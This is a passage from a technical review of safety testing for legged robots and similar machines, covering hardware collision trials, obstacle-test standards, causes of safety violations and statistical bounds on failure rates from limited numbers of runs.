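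They also list zero collisions for a third planner, which prepares for the worst disturbance its model allows, but they ran it only in simulation, never on the robot. They calculated its paths beforehand from a complete map of the obstacles, and these averaged 11.13 m. The zero therefore isn't comparable with the 12 and the 7.

The correction layer has its own mathematical guarantee about *regret*, which is the gap between the layer's total score and that of the best fixed correction rule, chosen after all the disturbances are known. Snyder and colleagues prove that even under the worst bounded disturbances, regret over T steps grows roughly in proportion to √T. The average regret per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, falling by about half when the run is four times as long.

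This is a worst-case guarantee about relative performance, and it doesn't rule out collisions. If the best fixed rule would hit a cylinder, the correction layer can hit it too without breaking the guarantee. The proof also assumes that deviations from the planned path follow a linear model, which describes a walking robot only approximately.

The disturbances in the hardware runs came from time delays, sensor noise and differences between the real robot and the model, and no one chose them to cause harm. In separate simulations of a racing vehicle, the correction layer failed in 6% of cases with random disturbances and 26% with adversarial ones. The vehicle and course were different, so these figures don't predict how adversarial disturbances would affect the Go1. But they are a good reason not to treat 7 crashes in 21 runs as a worst-case rate.

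### Standard obstacle tests

Published standards could make trials in different laboratories easier to compare, but the available obstacle tests are mainly for wheeled vehicles. ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.03 on A-UGV Object Detection and Protection* lists three active standards. ("A-UGV" stands for automatic, automated or autonomous unmanned ground vehicle.) One is F3381, a practice for describing the stationary obstacles used in tests. Another, F3265, dates from 2017, and ASTM reapproved it in December 2023.

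F3265 measures how much a vehicle slows down when the cylinder appears too close for it to stop in time. ASTM expects a collision in this case, so contact alone doesn't count as a failure. A vehicle that brakes from 1.5 m/s to 0.75 m/s before contact has lost three quarters of its kinetic energy, which is a safety benefit.

The ASTM F3265 test applies only where the vehicle is supposed to stop on its path, so it doesn't provide a way to score a quadruped that avoids the collision by sidestepping the cylinder. In December 2021, ASTM began work on a test in which vehicles may either stop near a stationary object or go round it.

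None of these tests includes an obstacle that keeps reacting to the robot. In F3265, the vehicle's arrival at the start line determines when the technician may insert the cylinder, but the cylinder doesn't then change course to follow the vehicle. This makes the test easier to repeat, but a vehicle can pass without facing an obstacle that responds to its evasive move.

Safety standards have had a gap for robots that must balance. BSI, the British standards body, notes in explaining the need for a new standard that ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, excludes them. The standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, another robot safety standard, doesn't cover industrial settings. ISO is drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots, but it leaves balancing robots to a separate project, ISO 25785-1.

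That project covers industrial robots that actively keep their balance, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached the committee stage by mid-2026, so experts were still reviewing it and its requirements could change. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. It excludes some difficult settings, such as extreme climates, underground sites and vertical surfaces.

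| Standard or project | Subject | Status | Does the obstacle react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3265 | Braking for an obstacle that appears suddenly | Active, reapproved in 2023 | Only in when it enters |
| ASTM F3381 | Describing stationary test obstacles | Active | No |
| ASTM project on stationary objects | Stopping near an object or going round it | Begun in 2021 | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | Safety of industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft by mid-2026 | The published scope sets no obstacle test |

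A team testing a quadruped against a reactive obstacle therefore has to write much of its own procedure. It can borrow parts of F3265, especially the fixed start, the announced number of runs and the camera checks. It would need to add a rule for how the obstacle moves, a limit on the obstacle's speed and a way to score sidesteps and falls.

### Why hardware trials are few

Time is one limit on the number of runs. If each run and its reset took five minutes, the 42 runs in the Go1 study would take three and a half hours. A thousand runs would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks, not counting repairs or rebuilding layouts. Even an F3265 test, with one vehicle and one cylinder, normally needs a technician and an operator. A trial with two moving blockers may need more people, since someone has to watch each machine.

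Damage can also spoil comparisons between runs. A fall may bend a leg or shift a camera by a few millimetres, and the team is then testing a slightly different robot. Repeating a simple run without obstacles after each fall can reveal a large change, but it takes extra time. If one planner causes more falls, the team should alternate between planners so that the second isn't always tested on a more worn robot.

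Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used only stationary obstacles in the humanoid hardware runs for *Not an Accident*, because a collision or sudden stop might damage the robot beyond repair, at a cost of $50,000, and because it is difficult to move several obstacles at exact speeds.

Slowing the robot and the obstacle makes a trial safer, but also easier for the controller to pass. At half speed, a robot has a quarter of the kinetic energy and needs a quarter of the braking distance, not counting the distance it covers while reacting. A controller that keeps its clearance at 0.5 m/s may therefore fail at 1.0 m/s with the same obstacle path. ASTM tests vehicles at half and full rated speed, and a quadruped team could also start slowly and increase the speed in steps. If the team stops before full speed to protect the robot, it should report the highest speed it reached, because the trial gives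 no direct evidence about higher speeds.

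## Safety violations found on real robots

### A corner cut in front of a moving blocker

For their blocking trial, Akella and colleagues reported the rule the obstacles followed, the required clearance and the moment of the violation. Two blockers moved between precomputed grid points as a quadruped crossed from cell to cell. The quadruped had to stay at least 0.3 m from both blockers, and it made two runs from the same start.

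About 20 seconds in, the quadruped began to cut the corner between two cells. A path between cells that meet only at a corner crosses a grid point, and the placement rule sent a blocker there. The quadruped reacted slowly, and the smaller of its two margins briefly dropped below zero before the robot corrected itself and walked on. It cut several more corners, and the margin dipped again at about 45 seconds in the first run and at about 60 and 70 seconds in the second, but it stayed positive each time. Akella and colleagues describe the two runs as similar. They don't state how far below zero the margin fell or for how long.

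They don't report any contact either, and the margin can't show whether any occurred because it treats both machines as points. The violation at 20 seconds may not have involved contact, and contact is possible during the later dips even though the margin stayed positive.

Akella and colleagues plausibly blame the slow reaction. No point on the floor is more than 6.4 m from the goal, and the second run was still going after 70 seconds. If timing began when the robot started moving, its average progress toward the goal was below 0.1 m/s, so it probably wasn't moving too fast to stop.

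The test itself may also have contributed to the violation. The placement rule could send a blocker to a corner when the quadruped was already within 0.3 m of it, which is likely when a robot cuts corners. A robot 0.2 m from the corner when the blocker set off would have had time to move another 10 cm away if the blocker needed two seconds to arrive, but might not have if the blocker was almost there. Without both machines' positions, readers can't tell which happened. The robot did break the safety rule, but the trial doesn't establish that a better controller would have obeyed it.

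### A drone that turns towards the robot

In the hardware trial by So and colleagues, a Unitree Go2 had to walk through four waypoints while a Crazyflie drone flew nearby and randomly changed its heading towards the robot. The safety filters controlled only the Go2. They were trained in simulation, where the drone flew straight at a constant speed, and their training did not include the program that steered the Go2 between waypoints. The trial therefore tested the filters against an obstacle that moved differently than it had in training.

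One of the filters, HJ, uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to estimate the greatest clearance the robot can maintain in each situation if everything moves as the model predicts. Suppose a drone is 2 m away, on a straight path that would miss a standing robot by 0.8 m. It needs to turn only 24° to head directly for the robot, and at 1 m/s it would arrive two seconds later. A filter whose model predicts a straight path is unlikely to act before the drone turns.

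So and colleagues show a case where the drone turned into the Go2's path. The robot collided with it when using HJ and avoided it when using LEAP, which rates a situation by how much effort an adversary would need to cause a failure. They also compared the filters on safety rate and on the robot's distance from its last waypoint after 30 seconds. The second measure matters because a robot could stay safe by avoiding the drone and never finishing its route. LEAP performed best, and HJI, which allows for a constant disturbance up to a fixed cap, came second.

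So and colleagues plot these results in a chart, and their account of the trial doesn't state the number of runs. The ranking is therefore more useful than the size of the differences. They also don't say whether each filter faced the same sequence of turns. If the turns were new each time, the drone may have been easier for one filter to handle than for another.

All the filters modelled the Go2 as a *unicycle*, which can drive forwards and turn but can't step sideways. A real Go2 can sidestep, so some collisions may have been avoidable.

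Another hardware trial suggests that the number of obstacles can also cause collisions. In *CN-CBF* (2026), a Crazyflie drone had to avoid five others flying between fixed waypoints. It collided when using either of two existing filters, C3BF and HO-CBF, but not when using the paper's own. The existing filters impose a separate safety condition for each obstacle, while the new one combines all the obstacles into a single condition. Separate conditions can conflict when avoiding one drone requires moving left and avoiding another requires moving right, even if slowing down earlier would have satisfied both. *CN-CBF* points out this difference between the filters, but the trial doesn't isolate it as the cause of the collisions.

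### A negative value without contact

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a doctoral thesis from October 2026, describes a wheeled delivery robot whose safety value fell below zero near a pedestrian. *CN-CBF*, which covers the same method, attributes the negative values to noisy measurements and differences between the robot and its model. The robot did not collide because the researchers had added a small buffer around the obstacle to allow for such errors.

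The value that fell below zero, called the barrier value here, is the distance to the pedestrian minus the buffer and a further amount that the software deducts for the robot's speed and its limited ability to brake or turn. It can therefore be negative while the robot is still outside the buffer.

For example, suppose that a robot is driving at 1 m/s towards a person who is standing still. It can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop, and the buffer is 0.2 m. It starts braking when the gap is 0.65 m:

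| Moment | Speed | Gap to the person | Gap minus buffer | Barrier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking starts | 1.0 m/s | 0.65 m | +0.45 m | −0.05 m |
| Half a second later | 0.5 m/s | 0.275 m | +0.075 m | −0.05 m |
| Robot stops | 0 | 0.15 m | −0.05 m | −0.05 m |

The barrier value is negative from the start because the robot can no longer stop outside the buffer. The robot enters the buffer about 0.3 seconds before it stops and never touches the person. If the person had stepped back during that second, the robot might not have entered the buffer.

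Whether such a run counts as a violation depends on which quantity the tester uses as the safety margin h. If h is the barrier value, the violation starts when the robot begins to brake, and if h is the gap minus the buffer, it starts about 0.7 seconds later. In the blocking trial, h was distance minus clearance, with no allowance for braking, so a negative value meant the quadruped was already too close. Adding up negative margins from the two trials would mix warnings with actual breaches.

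*VertexCBF* (2026) reports ten trials in which the delivery robot avoided pedestrians without a collision, although barrier values were again briefly negative. One reason is that a pedestrian may already be too close for any command to satisfy the safety condition when the robot's sensors first detect them. The filter then relaxes the condition because it must still send the robot a command.

The filter also holds each command until its next update. In these trials, it let the barrier value fall at a rate of at most 2.8 times its current size per second, or 14 cm/s at a value of 5 cm. Suppose the filter updates ten times a second and a pedestrian speeds up by 0.8 m/s just after an update. By the next update, the value has fallen by the permitted 1.4 cm plus another 8 cm, to about −4 cm. A buffer larger than this shortfall prevents contact, as long as the filter then responds in time.

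### Too little time to react

The blocking trial suggests that a slow reaction can cause a violation, but it doesn't show how the risk depends on the time available. The researchers behind *REBot* measured this in simulation by varying how long a Go2 had before an obstacle reached it. They compared their own controller with Agile But Safe, which is designed for running fast among stationary obstacles, and with a reactive method developed for drones. The table shows how often the robot avoided the obstacle:

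| Time available | REBot | Agile But Safe | Drone method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.5 s | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5–1.5 s | 65% | 11% | 9% |
| 1.5–4.0 s | 81% | 51% | 41% |

When the robot had less than half a second to react, nearly every attempt failed, so a collision is weak evidence of a poor controller. The choice of controller made the biggest difference when the robot had between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, so obstacles that leave about that much time are the most useful for comparing controllers.

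The team poked at a real Go2 with a stick, threw a ball at it and kicked at it. The robot avoided 56% of these attempts. A motion-capture system gave it accurate positions for itself and the obstacle, so perception errors don't explain the failures. The robot did better in simulation, and the team attributes the difference to delays in carrying out commands, varying floor friction and motor behaviour that the simulator didn't reproduce.

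The size of that drop is uncertain because *REBot* doesn't report the number of real attempts or how long the robot had to react to each one. Some of the pokes were slow enough for the robot to walk out of the way, so the 56% covers both easy and hard cases.

In the hardware attempts, obstacles also approached the robot only from the front, the sides and the diagonals between them. In simulation, the robot needed more time to avoid obstacles from behind, because a Go2's legs are better at jumping backwards than forwards. The hardware rate therefore leaves out a direction that was difficult in simulation.

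### Feet and low objects

A filter can keep the centre of a robot's body clear of an obstacle but still allow a foot to land on it. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Shield-Loco*, using a simulated Go2 that had to walk through dense clutter without stepping on objects that represented things such as phones, packages and cables.

The Shield-Loco paper compares its filter, which simulates the robot's whole body, with a control barrier function and a reachability filter, which both treat the robot as a unicycle. These two made the planned footsteps much safer than having no filter, but the robot still touched objects more often with them than with Shield-Loco.

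It is hard to choose a size for a simple model of the robot's outline. If small objects lie 0.4 m apart and the filter represents the robot as a disc 0.7 m wide, the disc can't pass between them, so the filter blocks the route even though the feet have plenty of room. If the tester shrinks the disc until it fits, it no longer covers the legs.

Shirwatkar and colleagues instead have the filter check where each foot will land. It simulates about five footsteps ahead, and if it predicts a collision, it tries hundreds of other foothold sequences. It also keeps each planned foothold at least 8 cm from every object.

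The simulated robot touched objects for an average of about 30 time steps per run. Most of these contacts happened while a leg was swinging or when the walking controller took an extra step. The planned footholds were safe, but the legs hit objects on the way to them. A safety margin calculated only from the footholds or from the centre of the body would have missed these contacts.

More computation sometimes made the results worse. With three rounds of search, the filter took roughly 200 to 260 milliseconds to plan, and the robot spent about 29 to 34 time steps in contact. With six rounds, planning took 560 to 640 milliseconds and contact rose to between 46 and 51 time steps. By the time a plan was ready, the robot had moved on, so a more carefully chosen set of footholds could be worse in practice. This is another form of late reaction. (The small differences deserve little weight, because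 several averages and spreads in the paper are identical for different settings.)

The team also ran the filter on a real Go2 in clutter and around larger obstacles. They describe all the hardware runs as successful, but they don't give the number of runs or count contacts, so their measurements of leg and foot contacts all come from simulation. The filter knew the shape and position of every obstacle in advance. For moving obstacles, they offer only an illustration of the robot changing its footholds as a ball approaches.

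### Obstacles outside the camera's view

A robot can't avoid an obstacle that its sensors miss. Zhang, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *SaferPath*, examined navigation programs that rely on an ordinary colour camera. They placed obstacles along the sides of simulated corridors, then added more in the middle, where they also blocked much of the camera's view. They tested three existing programs, with and without SaferPath, an added layer that estimates which areas are safe to cross and adjusts the route. The table gives the average number of collisions over 50 runs:

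| Program | Sides only | Sides and middle | Sides only, with SaferPath | Sides and middle, with SaferPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0.70 | 1.22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| ViNT | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.08 |
| NoMaD | 1.46 | 2.34 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With the extra obstacles, collisions rose by about 74% for GNM and 60% for NoMaD, and more than tripled for ViNT. Blocked views may not explain the whole increase, because the obstacles also left less room to pass and hid the landmarks that the programs use to navigate. With SaferPath, collisions stayed rare, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the robot may still hit something outside the camera's view.

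A moving blocker can take advantage of a camera's limited field of view. If the camera sees 70° from side to side, a blocker 1 m to one side of the robot's path is visible only when it is at least 1.4 m ahead. A blocker that starts less than 1.4 m ahead and moves in from the side can get much nearer before the robot sees it.

SaferPath's emergency response could make the problem worse. When SaferPath finds no safe path, the robot stops and turns towards more open space. In simulated tests with ViNT in a narrow corridor, this reduced collisions from 1.14 to 0.16 per run, but the corridor walls didn't move. If a blocker is approaching, turning away may take the blocker out of the camera's view while the robot is standing in its path.

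Zhang and colleagues also show a real Go2 avoiding stationary and moving obstacles with the same camera-based method, but they don't report how often it failed. The best hardware evidence in this area is still the two contacts in the trial of MacLin and colleagues' Spot. Camera errors were only one of several likely causes, so the trial doesn't show that a missed detection caused either contact.

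### Losing balance after a successful dodge

*REBot* uses one controller to dodge the obstacle and another to regain a stable stance, because dodging doesn't help much if the robot then falls over. On the real Go2, the avoidance rate was 56% and the recovery rate was 53%.

It isn't clear what the 53% recovery rate means. The paper's formula divides the number of recoveries by the number of successful dodges. On that definition, the robot failed to regain its balance after 47% of its successful dodges, and it both dodged and recovered in only 30% of all attempts. But the formula fits the results poorly. The recovery rate is lower than the avoidance rate in every comparison, and it is given as zero where the robot avoided nothing, although the formula would then require dividing by zero. The researchers may have divided by all attempts instead. In that case, the robot failed to recover after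 only about 5% of successful dodges.

The simulated results for obstacles that left 0.5 to 1.5 seconds show how much depends on this:

| How often a successful dodge ended without recovery | If the rate is a share of dodges | If the rate is a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Real Go2 | 47% | 5% |
| Simulation | 41% | 9% |
| Simulation without the recovery controller | 69% | 51% |

When the team removed the recovery controller, the robot failed to recover from at least half of its simulated dodges, but the avoidance rate fell only from 65% to 63%. A tester who recorded only the distance to the obstacle would have rated the two versions almost equally safe.

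A robot could fail to recover in *REBot* without falling, because the paper defines instability by the body's tilt, its height and the speed of its joints. It doesn't report falls separately. Shi and colleagues made a real ANYmal lose its balance, but they used false commands and sensor errors, with no obstacle to avoid.

### Which causes have appeared on hardware

The evidence for the different causes is uneven:

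| Cause | Evidence from real robots | Evidence from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Late reaction | A quadruped came too close to a blocker that moved to the corner it was cutting | Avoidance fell from 81% to 5% as the time available shrank |
| Obstacle breaks the motion model | A Go2 with the HJ filter collided with a drone that turned into its path | Brief pushes towards the robot caused collisions in a crowd |
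| Body treated as a point | No measured case in these trials | Filters with a unicycle model allowed more contact with low objects |
| Missed detection | Camera errors may have contributed to two contacts by a Spot | Collisions rose when obstacles also blocked the camera's view |
| Loss of balance during evasion | A Go2 sometimes failed to recover after a dodge, but the rate is unclear | Removing the recovery controller left at least half of dodges without recovery |

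Even in the hardware cases, researchers mostly inferred the cause from what they saw. They could test an explanation by changing one factor and repeating the run. In the blocking trial, this could mean delaying the quadruped's information about the blockers by another 0.2 s. If late reaction caused the violation and the blocker was approaching at 0.5 m/s, the lowest margin should fall by up to another 10 cm. If the margin barely changed over several runs, the cause was probably something else, perhaps a blocker that arrived too close to avoid. Ghosh and colleagues also delayed a humanoid's obstacle data, but only in simulation.

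## What a given number of trials supports

The blocking trial proves that its quadruped can break the safety rule, but two runs can't establish how often it does. A tester can rule out very few failure rates with so few runs.

### Bounds from clean runs and from failures

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of all runs, and the result of one run has no influence on the next. The chance that it completes N runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, it has a 35% chance of completing ten, so ten clean runs are no reason to dismiss a failure rate of 10%. By convention, testers dismiss a rate only if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't dismiss is the 95% upper bound:

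upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

| Runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If a robot completes N trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/N for large N. Each planner in Snyder and colleagues' Go1 study had 21 runs, so even a planner that never crashed in those runs could still have had a failure rate as high as 13% at that confidence level.

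Failures give a lower bound on the failure rate in the same way. A robot with failure rate p fails twice in a row with probability p², which reaches 5% only when p is at least 22%. If the quadruped broke the rule in both runs of the blocking trial, its failure rate under those conditions was probably above 22%. If it broke the rule in only one run, the lower bound drops to 2.5%.

Published bounds can differ slightly for the same data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, which is equivalent to an upper bound of 16.8% on the failure rate. The formula above gives 13.9%. The survey uses a two-sided interval, which puts half of the 5% chance of error at each end, while the formula puts all of it at the upper bound.

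*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* reports 50 trials for each of two walking controllers, with the robot going up and down a staircase in each trial. With the baseline controller, the robot's lower legs hit the stairs in 33 of the 50 trials. With the paper's own controller they never did, so its collision rate on those stairs was probably below 5.8%. The 33 trials contained 41 collisions, but the trial is the right unit to count because two collisions in the same trial may have the same cause.

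Readers need the number of runs to work out any of these bounds, so they can't do it for So and colleagues' drone trial.

### What the bounds take for granted

The formula assumes independent runs, and repeats from one starting position usually aren't independent. A hundred runs from the same start, with the obstacle on the same path, can show how often friction, delays and other uncontrolled factors cause a failure there, but they show almost nothing about other starts. Both runs of the blocking trial began from the same position, so even the 22% applies only to that start.

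In the Go1 study, each planner ran three times on each of seven layouts, for 21 runs in total. If repeats on a layout always ended the same way, there would be only seven independent results, and the upper bound on the crash rate of a planner that never crashed would be 35% instead of 13%. The appropriate bound is probably between the two.

Two recent works on other kinds of robot make the same point. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial tasks, a robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, so each job starts from the state the last one left. The benchmark's statistical guidance is to count runs instead of jobs, or to allow for the dependence between jobs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, notes that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, however often they tried each one. Likewise,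 a claim about unseen obstacle movements depends on how many different movements the researchers tried.

The runs must also come from a fixed distribution, meaning that the tester chooses the starts and obstacle movements in the same random way every time. A blocker that reacts to the robot can still meet this condition if it always follows the same rule and the tester draws the starting positions at random. The bound then applies to failures against that blocker from random starts, but not to other blockers or to everyday use.

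A search breaks the assumption because it uses earlier results to choose the next test. Suppose 1% of obstacle paths make a controller fail. Ten random paths will probably produce no failures, but a good search may find ten in a row. Ten failures in ten runs would give a lower bound of 74% on the share of dangerous paths, when the true share is 1%. Conversely, a search that gets stuck among harmless paths may produce 300 clean runs, but these don't show that fewer than 1% of all paths are dangerous.

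Finally, the robot and its software have to stay the same throughout the trials. If a team fixes the controller after a failure in run 40 and then completes 60 clean runs, only those 60 count towards the new version. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 4.9%, not the 3.0% that a hundred clean runs would give.

### The lowest margin in a random sample

Counting failures ignores how close the other runs came. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, use the numerical safety score instead. The tester draws N tests at random, records the lowest safety margin in each run and keeps the lowest of all, which serves as a *sampled worst case*. The result is that

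a new random run will have a lower margin with probability at most ε,

and the confidence in this statement is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With 299 runs and ε = 1%, the confidence is 95%.

The proof uses the margin q that a fraction ε of all runs fall below. If any of the N runs falls below q, the lowest recorded margin is also below q, and a new run has at most a probability ε of being lower still. The statement can therefore be wrong only if all N runs stay above q, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. This argument does not depend on how complicated the robot is, so the same number of runs is enough for a toy car or a quadruped.

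The bound limits how often worse runs occur, but not how bad they are. Suppose two robots each complete 299 random runs with a lowest margin of +5 cm. In the less than 1% of runs that are worse, one robot's margin might drop to +4 cm, while the other robot might walk into the obstacle at full speed. The bound is equally true of both. The corresponding quantity in finance is *Value-at-Risk*, a loss that will be exceeded with no more than a chosen probability, and it has the same limitation.

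A margin based on distance at least has a trivial lower limit. In the blocking trial, h could never fall below −0.3 m, because a distance can't be negative. But this limit doesn't indicate how hard a collision would be.

Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, apply the same reasoning to how quickly the margin shrinks. They record a robot's state at regular intervals in random runs and look for the largest number γ for which

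next margin ≥ γ × size of current margin

holds at every recorded step. If a margin falls from 0.40 to 0.36 m in one step and from 0.10 to 0.05 m in another, the ratios are 0.9 and 0.5, so γ can be at most 0.5. A negative γ means that the sample contains a violation. If γ isn't negative, they can bound the probability that a random run contains a steeper decline.

The method was tested on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. It verified the Robotarium's simulator but found violations on the real robots. The method keeps each test parameter, such as an obstacle's position, fixed throughout a run, so to include an obstacle that reacts to the robot and blocks it, a tester would have to treat the obstacle's rule as part of the system and draw only the starting conditions at random.

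### Adding a measured sim-to-real gap

A simulator makes 299 runs easy to do, but the Robotarium result shows that a bound obtained in simulation may not hold on hardware. The difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and on hardware is called the *sim-to-real gap*. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured this gap for a quadruped and added it to the simulation.

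They modelled the quadruped as a unicycle. For each measurement, they sent the real robot to a random point, gave it a random walking and turning command, and recorded its position 0.1 s later. The gap was the difference between the recorded position and the model's prediction. They held the command for a full second so that the next measurement would start from a fresh situation.

The estimate was the largest gap found in 100 measurements. By the same formula as before, a new random measurement would stay within that gap at least 97% of the time, with 95% confidence. For the Robotarium, 600 measurements raised the 97% to 99.5%, and a larger set of 2,400 was consistent with this.

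They then simulated the unicycle with a random error added at every step, up to the size of the measured gap. The simulated robot had to cross a five-by-five grid with five stationary obstacles, and the start, goal and obstacles changed from run to run. A controller passed if the sample supported a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. This takes about 300 clean runs. (The paper gives the number of runs as 300 in one place and 500 in another.)

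The controller that passed then ran on the real quadruped without further tuning and succeeded in all ten randomised hardware runs the paper reports. On the Robotarium, where three non-adversarial robots were also moving, all 40 runs succeeded.

Taken alone, ten clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 40 with a rate of up to 7.2%. The case for a lower rate depends on the simulation, but the 97% applies to a single step of 0.1 s, and a run could last up to 200 steps. If 3% of steps exceeded the measured gap, a full-length run would contain six such steps on average. These steps would not necessarily cause a collision, but the 97% and the 99% don't combine into a guarantee for a whole run on hardware. Akella and colleagues claim only that a controller that does well in the simulation should be likely to do well on the robot.

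The simulated errors are also random, so they partly cancel out. If each step had a position error of up to 1 cm and the controller didn't correct it, random errors would typically add up to about 10 cm over 200 steps. An adversary would prefer a steady drift, because moving the robot 1 cm to the left at every step would put it 2 m off without any step exceeding the 1 cm limit.

Testing several controllers and keeping one that passes makes a lucky pass more likely. Akella and colleagues went through at least ten sets of controllers for each robot. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs by luck. With ten such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Testing the chosen controller again on new runs would address this. The paper in effect includes such a check, since it also reports 20,000 random simulated runs with each final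 controller, and these support the original bound.

### Searching for the largest gap

Random measurements may miss the conditions in which a simulator is most wrong. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, searched for these conditions on a Unitree A1 quadruped walking without obstacles. The robot received a command to walk at a speed between 0.2 m/s backwards and 0.3 m/s forwards, and its score was positive if it reached that speed without overshooting too far and then held it for a second.

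Here the gap is the difference between the robot's real and simulated scores for the same command. A simple inequality links the two:

lowest real score ≥ lowest simulated score − largest gap.

Both quantities on the right come from *Bayesian optimisation*, a search that fits a smooth curve to the results so far, then tries the setting whose result could plausibly be the most extreme.

The lowest simulated score was 0.014, a narrow pass. The largest gap between simulated and real scores in the laboratory was 0.105, so the real score there could be as low as −0.091. The worst laboratory run failed with a score of −0.045, which is within the predicted limit. The gap rose to 0.127 on a ramp of about 4°, where the robot did worst when walking backwards. The gaps on grass and sand were almost the same.

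Unlike the sampled worst case, this limit concerns how bad the result can be. It applies to the average score for each command, so a single unlucky run can fall below it. It also needs stronger assumptions. The search assumes that the score changes smoothly with the command, and the tester has to specify numerically how smoothly. This smoothness assumption is doubtful for legged robots, whose responses can change abruptly, and would be even more doubtful in a test with moving obstacles.

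The researchers attributed the laboratory failure to the battery, which lost voltage as it drained and left the motors too weak for the highest speed. By the end of the session, the robot was in effect a different system, even though its software had not changed.

### Almost-safe sets

A single failure rate also hides where the failures are. A robot that fails in 2% of random runs may fail rarely everywhere, or always when it starts fast and close to an obstacle. Weng and colleagues therefore describe a robot's safety by a set of conditions, such as combinations of current and commanded speed. In their 2022 study, a set is *almost safe* if a run that starts at random inside it ends in failure with probability at most ε. To establish this with confidence 1 − β, they need

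N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

runs in a row that start in the set, don't fail and don't leave it. For ε = 2% and β = 0.1%, N is 342. This is the earlier formula rearranged, and with ε = 1% and β = 5% it gives the familiar 299.

Nobody knows the right set in advance, so an algorithm has to find it. The algorithm divides the conditions into cells, for example 0.2 m/s wide, and starts with a set that is probably too large. It then removes conditions that led to a failure and adds new conditions that a safe run reaches. Each change resets the count of safe runs, and the algorithm stops when the count reaches 342.

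The search took an average of 619 simulated runs for one controller on Digit, a humanoid robot. About 116 of those runs ended in a fall or failed to start properly. At five minutes a run, the same search on hardware would take more than 50 hours, and few laboratories could tolerate that many falls.

The almost-safe sets had some unexpected shapes. Rabbit, a simple two-legged robot that moves in a plane, could speed up to 1.5 m/s safely but tended to fall when told to slow abruptly from that speed. Similar controllers on two other two-legged robots, Cassie and Digit, had almost-safe sets of about the same size, but one coped with sudden acceleration and the other with sudden braking. With a different controller, Cassie stayed up when its commanded speed switched back and forth slowly or quickly, but fell at frequencies in between. A blocker that repeatedly advances and retreats could force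 a similar pattern of speed changes, so a tester should try several frequencies.

The real Digit had a related fault that could make it fall when an operator moved the speed joystick back and forth. A firmware update seems to have fixed it. Any almost-safe set from before the update would apply only to the robot with its old firmware.

The stated confidence is somewhat too high, because the algorithm gets a new chance to pass after every reset. An unsafe set has at most a 0.1% chance of passing all 342 runs, but if the algorithm tries 100 unsafe sets, the chance that one of them passes could be nearly 10%. Testing the final set with 342 new runs would remove this problem. The runs also start from the centres of cells, so they could miss a narrow band of dangerous conditions between the centres.

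### Which test is more aggressive

The same sets can be used to compare tests. In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-Based Safety Testing*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) call test A more aggressive than test B only if the robot's almost-safe set against A lies inside its almost-safe set against B, and is smaller. They argue that a higher failure rate, such as 17% of runs with one blocker against 10% with another, isn't enough, because a robot that passes the harder test should also pass the easier one.

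In one simulation, a lead car tried to make the car behind crash into it. A driving policy trained to cause crashes produced the highest failure rate over 1,000 random runs. But when the lead car began 10 m ahead in the next lane, this policy cut in too early and the other car stopped in time. From the same start, a simple scripted policy waited longer before cutting in and braking, and caused a crash. A car that passed a test against only the trained policy could therefore still fail against the scripted one, despite the trained policy's higher failure rate.

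Checking the claim that test A is more aggressive than test B takes fewer runs than computing the almost-safe sets for both. The tester finds the almost-safe set against A, then runs B from random starts inside it. A failure refutes the claim. For ε = 1% and β = 0.01%, 917 runs without a failure support it, as long as they don't go far outside the set. Among the 20 ordered pairs of the five driving policies, ten met this standard, four needed a full calculation of the second set, and six ended in a collision.

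The force of a push is an equally poor predictor of a fall. In simulation, a Cassie slowing down at 0.2 m/s withstood a 20 N sideways push but fell under a 10 N one. Another Cassie controller was weak against pushes from a different direction, so the best order for testing pushes depended on the controller.

Weng and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. Two testers who use the same set of tests, and differ only in how they order them or how often they try each one, find failures equally fast on average over all conceivable robots. This is because for every robot that is weak against large pushes, there is a conceivable robot that is weak against small ones.

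The theorem matters less in practice than it seems to. Real robots obey physics and come from engineers with similar aims, so some tests are more likely than others to find failures. For example, Shi and colleagues' trained attacker toppled a simulated robot that had survived a thousand standard push tests. Weng and colleagues accept that knowledge of the robot can make one method better than another. The theorem does rule out using results from one robot to claim that a search will work well on any robot.

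### Comparing two controllers with few runs

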